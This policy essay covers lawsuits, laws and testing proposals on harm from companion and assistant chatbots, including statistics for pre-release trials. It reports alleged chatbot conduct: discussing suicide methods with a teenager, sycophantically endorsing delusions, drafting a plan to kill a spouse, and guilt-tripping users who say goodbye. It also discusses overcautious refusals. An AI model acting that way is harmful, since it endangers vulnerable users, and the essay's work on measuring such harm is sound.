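***Garcia v. Character Technologies.*** Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot playing a fictional character, and that the company had designed the app to cause such attachment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. Judges assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence.

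***Raine v. OpenAI.*** The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch before a competing Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Raine broke its terms by getting around its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous information in another.

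**Allan Brooks** has also sued. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that OpenAI and Altman deliberately cut safety testing short and designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic. It also alleges that they knew ChatGPT would cause depression and psychosis in some users but gave no warning. Tech Justice Law's parallel complaint for Jacob Irwin, who came to believe in a theory of faster-than-light travel, alleges that his delusions led to 63 days of psychiatric inpatient care. The claim that OpenAI and Altman knew of these harms may be the hardest to prove. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance before the April update, which suggests that it recognised a risk but doesn't show that it knew ChatGPT would cause psychosis.

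A more recent suit concerns danger to someone other than the user. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then drew up a "personalized plan" for killing him. A court would have to decide how to divide responsibility for such a plan between the woman and OpenAI.

#### Design defects and missing warnings

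Many of these suits treat the chatbot as a defective product. California, where many of them are pending, has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if, when used in a foreseeable way, it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Courts consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product.

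The second test makes developers' experiments important evidence. If a company compared two versions of a model and released the more sycophantic one, a plaintiff could argue that the other version was a feasible safer design. The company could answer that the safer version was worse at mathematics or less comforting to lonely people. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it decided how far to roll back GPT-4o. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the design was a substantial cause of their own injury, which an experiment's average results can't establish.

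In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must show that the company knew or, given the science of the time, could have known about a danger that ordinary users wouldn't have recognised, and that the lack of an adequate warning contributed to the injury. The claim can succeed even if the design was reasonable. A company can't fully protect itself by refusing to test, because the law covers dangers it could have discovered. But a test that reveals a danger is clear evidence that the company knew about it, which gives companies some reason not to test thoroughly.

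It is unclear how much a warning would have helped, since Brooks carried on despite his own suspicions. Plaintiffs may need to specify what a warning should have said and when it should have appeared.

#### The coordinated California cases

When cases in different California courts raise similar questions, the Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, can have a single judge handle them together. The parties then don't have to argue about the same documents and legal points many times. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff keeps a separate case and must prove their own injury.

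Many of the suits against OpenAI are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, had filed a dozen complaints with other lawyers before October 2026. On October 14 it filed four more, which it expects to join the proceeding. Coordination could give plaintiffs more of OpenAI's internal test results, although courts often keep such documents confidential. If the parties settle, as in *Garcia*, the public may learn little about what the tests found.

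### What statutes require

Lawsuits deal with harm after it has happened. Legislatures can set duties in advance, but few of the new chatbot laws require testing. The table compares California's SB 243, New York's law on AI companions, the European Union's AI Act, and draft rules on humanlike chatbots that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025.

| Law | Testing before release | Telling users it is an AI | Procedures for a user in crisis |
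|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York's companion law | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Only for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | No specific rule |
| China's draft rules | A security assessment at launch | Yes | Yes, including a human taking over |

#### California and New York

SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That wording may include general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They must also publish and follow a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and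 that it's time to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their crisis referrals. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires AI companions to have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and to remind users of all ages at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

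Neither law requires the operator to show that its procedure works before releasing a new model. Delusions, false agreement and emotional reliance can also occur without any mention of suicide, and the reminders are the only protection against them. A reminder might help a user who believes the chatbot is a person, but it would probably do little for someone like Brooks, who knew he was talking to a machine and believed its mathematics.

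Some American laws on children's online services come closer to requiring a check before release. According to the December letter, Maryland requires companies to assess the impact of products that children use, and Vermont imposes a duty of care towards children.

#### The European Union

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned some systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the techniques materially impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of age, disability or their social or economic situation.

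It isn't clear how far the ban applies to sycophancy. It can cover a technique that distorts people's behaviour without aiming to, so it could apply even when nobody intended a chatbot to mislead them. But a chatbot that agrees with a false belief in sincere-sounding words isn't obviously using a "purposefully manipulative" technique. A companion chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye fits the ban better, though keeping someone online for another minute is probably not significant harm. The ban also doesn't prescribe a test, so developers have to decide for themselves how to check whether their products comply.

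The Act does require testing of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them fail, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must assess. But the code addresses manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. That description fits Anthropic's simulated influence campaign far better than it fits ChatGPT's promises to Micky Small. A developer could therefore meet the code's requirements on manipulation without simulating a month of conversation with a lonely user.

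#### China

The Chinese draft dealt most directly with attachment. It barred providers from designing chatbots with the goal of replacing human contact or causing addiction. Chatbots had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and companion services could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave. Several of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded would seem to break that rule.

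The draft also required a provider to carry out a security assessment when it launched a humanlike service, and again when the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Of the four, this comes closest to a general duty to check a companion before release. However, the draft restricted content that threatens national security or spreads rumours, so a good assessment would not necessarily mean the chatbot is good for its users. The requirement for a person to take over when a user mentions suicide could help in an emergency, but staff may then read very private conversations.

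#### Regulatory inquiries

Regulators can also ask companies about testing without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, both before and after release. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Regulators can use such an inquiry to learn about tests that companies don't publish, but it doesn't by itself require companies to run better ones.

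### Free speech, vagueness and innovation

In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write, because users have a right to receive it. The judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than about the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check or a memory feature, but harder to apply to sycophancy, because a model's tendency to agree exists only in what it writes.

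Requiring companies to test can also raise free speech problems. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought the law probably compelled companies to express opinions about speech and to act as censors for the state. A law that required a developer to report how often its model endorses a delusional user's beliefs would be easier to defend, because it would require a measurement rather than an opinion, but a court might still regard it as compelled speech. The states' deception claims are less vulnerable to a free speech challenge, because the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising.

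The second objection is that nobody can obey a rule against "harmful" or "sycophantic" outputs without knowing what those words cover. Even clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is acceptable. Negligence law has long relied on an equally general standard, reasonable care, which courts make more precise case by case. But developers of a new technology may wait years for those decisions, and until then their safest legal choice may be to make the chatbot overcautious.

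Critics also argue that such demands slow innovation and favour large companies that can afford lawyers and auditors. A small developer can afford a replay test such as DelusionEval, but independent audits, incident teams and lawsuits in nine state courts cost far more. McCuskey told reporters that he expects AI to cure cancer and that the states don't want to impede it, but that "it can't hurt our children". Stronger protection for children doesn't settle how much risk adults may accept in return for a useful or comforting product.

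OpenAI and many other companies would prefer uniform rules to different ones in each state. Opsahl reports that the Kansas attorney general, Kris Kobach, replied that waiting for them would be "foolish", because most of the more than 150 AI bills before Congress have not received a committee vote. The states' suits may eventually produce something close to a national standard, since OpenAI is unlikely to build a separate version of ChatGPT for one state. But a settlement with one company would not bind its competitors, and the negotiators might choose requirements that are easy to verify, such as break reminders, over tests that show whether a model strengthens users' delusions.

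## What evidence should a release decision rest on?

The attorneys general asked companies to test for sycophantic and delusional outputs, but they didn't specify which results should prevent a model's release. Psychiatrists, AI researchers and specialists in medical software have published partial answers, which can be combined into a five-stage testing programme: artificial conversations, conversations with experts, a trial with consenting volunteers, a limited release, and monitoring with a way to withdraw the model.

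A developer should decide what counts as passing each stage before it sees the results. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for AI in hospitals, requires acceptance criteria set in advance, named people responsible for each step, a rollback procedure and a record of unresolved risks. OpenAI had no such criteria for sycophancy in April 2025, so it had to decide how much weight to give its testers' unease when it already had favourable A/B test results.

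### From harm to test

A grader can flag manipulative language in a reply, but this doesn't show whether the language changed anyone's decision. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes experiments that link a model's behaviour to changes in people. Once an experiment has shown such a link, developers can test for the behaviour alone, which is much less expensive. In experiments on quarrels, for example, people were less willing to apologise after approving replies than after disapproving ones, so developers have reason to count how often a model wrongly takes the user's side.

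| Harm | Outcome in the user | Behaviour that stands in for it | Test | Result that should delay release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs strengthened | More certainty, less openness to contrary evidence | Endorsing the belief or adding to it | Simulated users and replayed logs, at several lengths | Endorsement in over 5% of replayed replies, or a rate that climbs with length |
| Emotional reliance | Distress at separation, lost sleep, less time with people | Pressing users to stay, discouraging other relationships | 300 simulated goodbyes | Any manipulative farewell |
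| Worse judgment about other people | Less willingness to apologise when at fault | Siding with whoever is typing | The same quarrel, told by each party in turn | Backing the party at fault in over 10% of quarrels |
| Persuasion toward falsehood | More false beliefs after using the chatbot | Inventing evidence, or selecting facts that mislead | Fact-checks of whole conversations | More misleading claims than the previous version made |

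The proposals don't set pass marks for these four harms, so the figures in the last column are examples. The first two limits are strict but achievable. In the DelusionEval replay test, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of replies, though Claude Opus 4.7 would have failed with 12.3%. The companion app Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in 200 attempts.

Measuring the outcomes in the second column requires real people. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, points out that two users can write similar messages in very different states of mind. He suggests asking participants after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers could then find out how the participants slept that night.

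### How many artificial conversations are enough?

Testing starts with simulated conversations because a failure there hurts nobody. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) points to a similar rule in medicine, where drug developers must complete staged preclinical tests to limit the risk to vulnerable patients. Some companies already work this way. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coach that people use between therapy sessions. Its developer simulates whole conversations with clients, compares the automated grader's scores with human ratings, and has an outside security company try to make the coach fail.

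A developer would hope to see no examples of the most serious failures, such as encouraging a suicide plan. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n. Zero failures in 30,000 conversations therefore puts the limit at about 1 in 10,000. One failure would raise it to about 1.6 in 10,000.

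Even one serious failure in 10,000 conversations can matter at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI estimates that about 560,000 users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. If each of them had one conversation like those in the test, the model would fail seriously about 56 times a week.

The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent, which artificial ones seldom are. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) expands 18 real cases into 2,160 scenarios by varying the user's age, gender, income and other details, so each case has 120 variants. A model that mishandles one variant will probably mishandle others. If ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same case, and m is the number of variants per case, then N conversations are worth about

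N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 2,160 scenarios are worth about 167. Expanding the same 18 cases into 30,000 scenarios would raise that only to 179, so zero failures would put the rate below about 1.7%, not 0.01%. Developers would learn much more from new cases than from new variants.

Frequent failures are easier to measure. For a score p from n independent conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60% on conversations about suicide and self-harm through the API, with a margin of 14 points, which corresponds to about 47 conversations. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 conversations. An automated test of that size is affordable and would let Anthropic distinguish between models that can't be told apart by their published scores.

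Testers should also check that the test works. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* includes a chatbot instructed to be harmful. If a test gave that chatbot a good score, nobody should trust the test's score for a new model. One run per scenario is too few, according to the same study, because a model's replies vary by chance.

### What experts can notice

Experts can find faults that nobody has written a test for. They can also use the complete product over several days, with voice and memory switched on. Morrin compares this to assessing trainee doctors, who talk with trained actors for dozens of turns while examiners consider the whole interview.

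Suppose ten experts each have 20 conversations with a new model. If it has a fault that appears in 1% of conversations, there is an 87% chance that at least one expert will see it. For a fault that appears in 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 2%. Experts are therefore useful for finding common faults that are hard to define, such as a tone that is slightly too eager to please.

Each expert should write down their concerns before seeing any scores or hearing from colleagues. If two of them describe the same problem, the release should wait until the developer has built a test for it and run that test on both the old and new versions. This would turn an impression that the model feels "off" into a result the developer can weigh against its other evidence.

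### What only a human trial can answer

A trial with real people can show whether a chatbot changes their beliefs, habits and relationships. Unlike tests with simulated users, it can show whether people grow more attached to the chatbot after the novelty wears off, or whether they apologise to a friend after asking the chatbot about a quarrel.

The developer would randomly assign consenting adults to the new version, the current version or no chatbot, and measure the outcomes at the start, after four weeks and again some months later. Comparing each version with no chatbot would show whether either does any good. The British attachment trial by Kirk and colleagues is a model for protecting participants. Participants could use a "Report Harm" button to end a session and alert the researchers, though they used it only for technical problems. They also received weekly debriefings and, at the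 end, a full explanation of the study.

The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 4% of the population, takes about 1,570 people per group. An effect of 0.2 takes about 390.

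The three-week trial of flattery by Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 on satisfaction with social life. It had 1,364 participants in four groups, about 340 in each if the groups were equal. By this formula, a trial of that size would detect an effect of 0.1 only about a quarter of the time.

Measuring the same outcome before the trial reduces the number of people needed, because researchers can adjust for differences that already existed. If scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, about 800 people per group are enough. Even the larger trial, with about 4,710 people across three groups, would not be expensive for a major developer. Wages for five hours per person, at the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, would total about £283,000.

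A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so a finding of "no significant difference" shouldn't be enough to pass. The developer should have to show that any worsening is probably smaller than a limit set in advance, such as 0.1 standard deviations. The British trial would have met this standard for emotional health, where the confidence interval ran from 0.05 worse to 0.05 better. It would have failed a similar limit on attachment, which clearly increased. In *Clinical Trials for Generative AI Mental Health Interventions*, Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, also recommends reporting the number needed to harm. That number was 23 in the British trial, meaning that one extra person showed early signs of dependence for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model.

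Delusions, suicide and violence are too rare for a trial of this size to measure. If none of 1,570 people using the new version became delusional, that would rule out only rates above about 1 in 520. At that rate, about 1.5 million of 800 million users would become delusional. A trial can measure milder changes that may come earlier, such as growing certainty or lost sleep, but nobody has yet shown how well these predict delusions.

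### Limited release, monitoring and withdrawal

Before release, the developer can run the new model in the background on real conversations. Both the new and current models reply to each message, but the user sees only the current model's reply, and graders compare the two. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends such "shadow deployments" for high-risk uses. They cover unusual conversations that testers fail to imagine, but they can't show how a user would have responded to the new model.

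The same paper recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria set in advance. If a company with 800 million weekly users gave the new version to a random 0.25% of them, it could compare 2 million people with 2 million others. With the imperfect detector described earlier, detecting a rise of a fifth in signs of psychosis or mania within a week would take about 1.7 million people in each group, so this rollout would be large enough, but no trial with volunteers could be.

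Stopping criteria matter because developers watch the results as they arrive. If a company checks ten times during a test for a difference at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of finding one even if the versions are equally safe. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. But for a possible rise in suicidal conversations, a company might reasonably accept more false alarms to stop the test sooner.

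People in a random rollout haven't consented the way trial participants have, which is a good reason to complete the earlier stages first. OpenAI has proposed trying some models on volunteers before launch. That solves the consent problem, but people who sign up for an experimental chatbot may differ from other users.

Monitoring after release has to include harm that never appears in a chat. Dohnány and colleagues propose a central reporting system for users, teachers and therapists, modelled on the British "yellow card" scheme for side effects of medicines. Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and, with consent, link patients' chat logs to hospital admissions and changes in medication. New cases could then be used to design new tests. Similarly, reports of medical device failures that affected some racial groups led to guidelines for more representative testing.

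A company also needs to know who can order a model's withdrawal, what would trigger it and which version will replace the model. The version OpenAI restored in its April 2025 rollback was also sycophantic, so any replacement should first pass the same tests as the new model.

### Better than the last model, or safe enough?

Comparing a new model with the previous one is much easier than showing that the new model is safe. To show that it is safe, evaluators need to know how often each kind of conversation occurs in real use and how many mistakes the grader makes. In a comparison, both models face the same conversations and the same grader, so many errors in the mix of conversations or in the grading affect both scores. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* compares three generations of OpenAI models this way, using identical user messages and system prompts.

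Testing both models on the same conversations also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old model fails 55 of 1,000 independent conversations and the new one fails 40. If the developer used a different thousand for each model, equally good models would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time. But if the developer used the same thousand for both, and both models failed 30 of the same conversations, then the old model alone failed 25 and the new model alone failed 10. Equally good models would split those 35 conversations at least this unevenly only about 2% of the time.

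But a model can be less harmful than its predecessor and still behave badly. On the ChatGPT website, Kirgis and colleagues found about a third as much harmful behaviour in GPT-5 as in GPT-4o, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

Comparisons with the last version can also hide a slow decline. If a developer accepts any update that scores no more than one percentage point below its predecessor, a model that starts at 95% could fall to 85% over ten updates that all pass. Such gradual change is plausible. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by 0.95 points a year, on a ten-point scale, across 100 models from many companies. At that pace, a company that released an update every month would see a rise of only 0.08 points each time.

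A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum score and by comparing every new version with a fixed reference model as well as with the previous version. It should save the reference model's replies and rescore them whenever it changes the grader, so that it doesn't mistake more lenient grading for progress. It should also keep some test conversations out of training, because a model can learn to handle familiar cases without becoming safer in general.

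### How far does the comparison with drugs hold?

In *From bans to recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) argues for treating companion chatbots more like medicines. Before launch, companies would have to show that a product stays within guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators could recall products already on the market. Bernstein's main economic argument is that a company that makes its chatbot less addictive loses users to competitors that don't, so every company must meet the same minimum standard.

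Drug trials offer a sensible order for testing, from small safety studies to larger studies of benefit and then surveillance. Clinical Leader (2026) describes a proposal by Jacqueline You and four colleagues to adapt these phases to AI in healthcare. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar sequence for medical devices that use generative AI. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), a device would first take the equivalent of a medical licensing exam, then undergo some real-world testing, and perhaps face further checks after approval. The FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician.

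Chatbots differ from drugs in ways that make such a system harder to apply. A drug's chemical composition normally stays the same after the trial. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) notes that AI systems can change when they are updated or retrained, or because of their surroundings. A chatbot also has no fixed dose, since one person may use it for five minutes and another all night.

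A general-purpose chatbot doesn't have a single intended use either, yet the FDA decides what counts as a medical device largely by its purpose. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates this approach. Someone may ask for help with a letter and later confide in the chatbot about a divorce. Bernstein would instead judge products by their effects on health. But it's unclear what a chatbot used for companionship should be compared with, because companionship has no equivalent of the median clinician.

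In other respects, chatbots are easier to oversee than drugs. A developer can see how people use its product, divide users into random groups and replace a faulty version within a day. These are reasons to rely more on monitoring after release, which the FDA is considering for medical devices, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This works only if developers do the monitoring, and Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found a plan for it in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Developers can also detect harm through monitoring only after someone has suffered it, so monitoring is a poor substitute for testing before release whether a model encourages suicide.

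The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objects that FDA rules would add costs and make mental health chatbots less accessible, even though these products offer general coping skills and don't treat disease. The concern about access is reasonable, especially for people who can't afford therapy, but a product can worsen someone's illness without claiming to treat it. The evidence required could depend on a product's reach, with automated tests for a small wellness app and a human trial for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

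### Is there time to test every update?

Companies update their models too often to run a four-week human trial each time, but replay tests such as DelusionEval are cheap enough to run on every update. A developer could reserve human trials for new models, major changes to memory or personality, and a regular check perhaps twice a year. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues for medical AI, in which developers update a model during a continuing trial instead of freezing it for one evaluation.

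A company should run a new trial whenever an update moves the automated scores for sycophancy, attachment or delusions outside a set range, in either direction. It shouldn't judge whether an update is minor by what it meant to change, since OpenAI expected even its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle. Areán would similarly send therapy chatbots "back to testing" if they begin to interact in new ways after a trial.

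### Can vulnerable people take part?

Researchers can't ethically give someone with psychosis a chatbot they expect to worsen the illness. But if every trial excludes people with psychosis, they will first use a new model after its release, without a doctor watching. Researchers can use simulated users to screen out the worst versions. They could then recruit patients who already use chatbots and, under clinical supervision, randomly assign them to their usual version or one expected to be safer. Morrin proposes supervised experiments that compare levels of sycophancy and ways of ending a conversation.

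Such trials would need a doctor who can withdraw a patient, and patients would have to be well enough to consent. The trials would still be too small to measure effects on suicide or new psychosis, but they could show whether patients sleep better, hold their beliefs less firmly or keep taking their medication.

### Aren't the thresholds arbitrary?

Limits such as 5% of replies or 0.1 standard deviations are arbitrary, but any company that releases a model accepts some level of failure, and an unstated limit is easier to relax when a launch is due. A company can justify its limit by estimating how many people would be harmed at that level, how well the safest existing model performs, and what users would lose from a delay. If it publishes the full results, others can apply a stricter or looser limit.

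The rule also needs to allow for uncertainty. If the limit is 5% and a model scores 4% with a margin of error of 3 points, the developer should run more conversations before deciding. Otherwise a model could pass a small test by luck.

### Would strict tests make chatbots cold?

An overcautious model would do well on most of the tests in the table. Morrin warns that ending a conversation abruptly may do harm, and compares it to a psychotherapist walking out when the discussion gets difficult. This is a good reason to test refusals too, although his evidence comes from therapy and crisis lines and doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal has the same effect.

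The release rules should therefore also delay any new version that does clearly worse on overcorrection. In the human trial, researchers should ask whether people felt helped, whether they followed good advice and whether they switched to another chatbot.

A trial may show that a warmer version of a chatbot makes lonely people happier and also slightly more reliant on it. A statistical threshold can't determine which effect matters more, but if the developer publishes both results, adults can weigh them for themselves.
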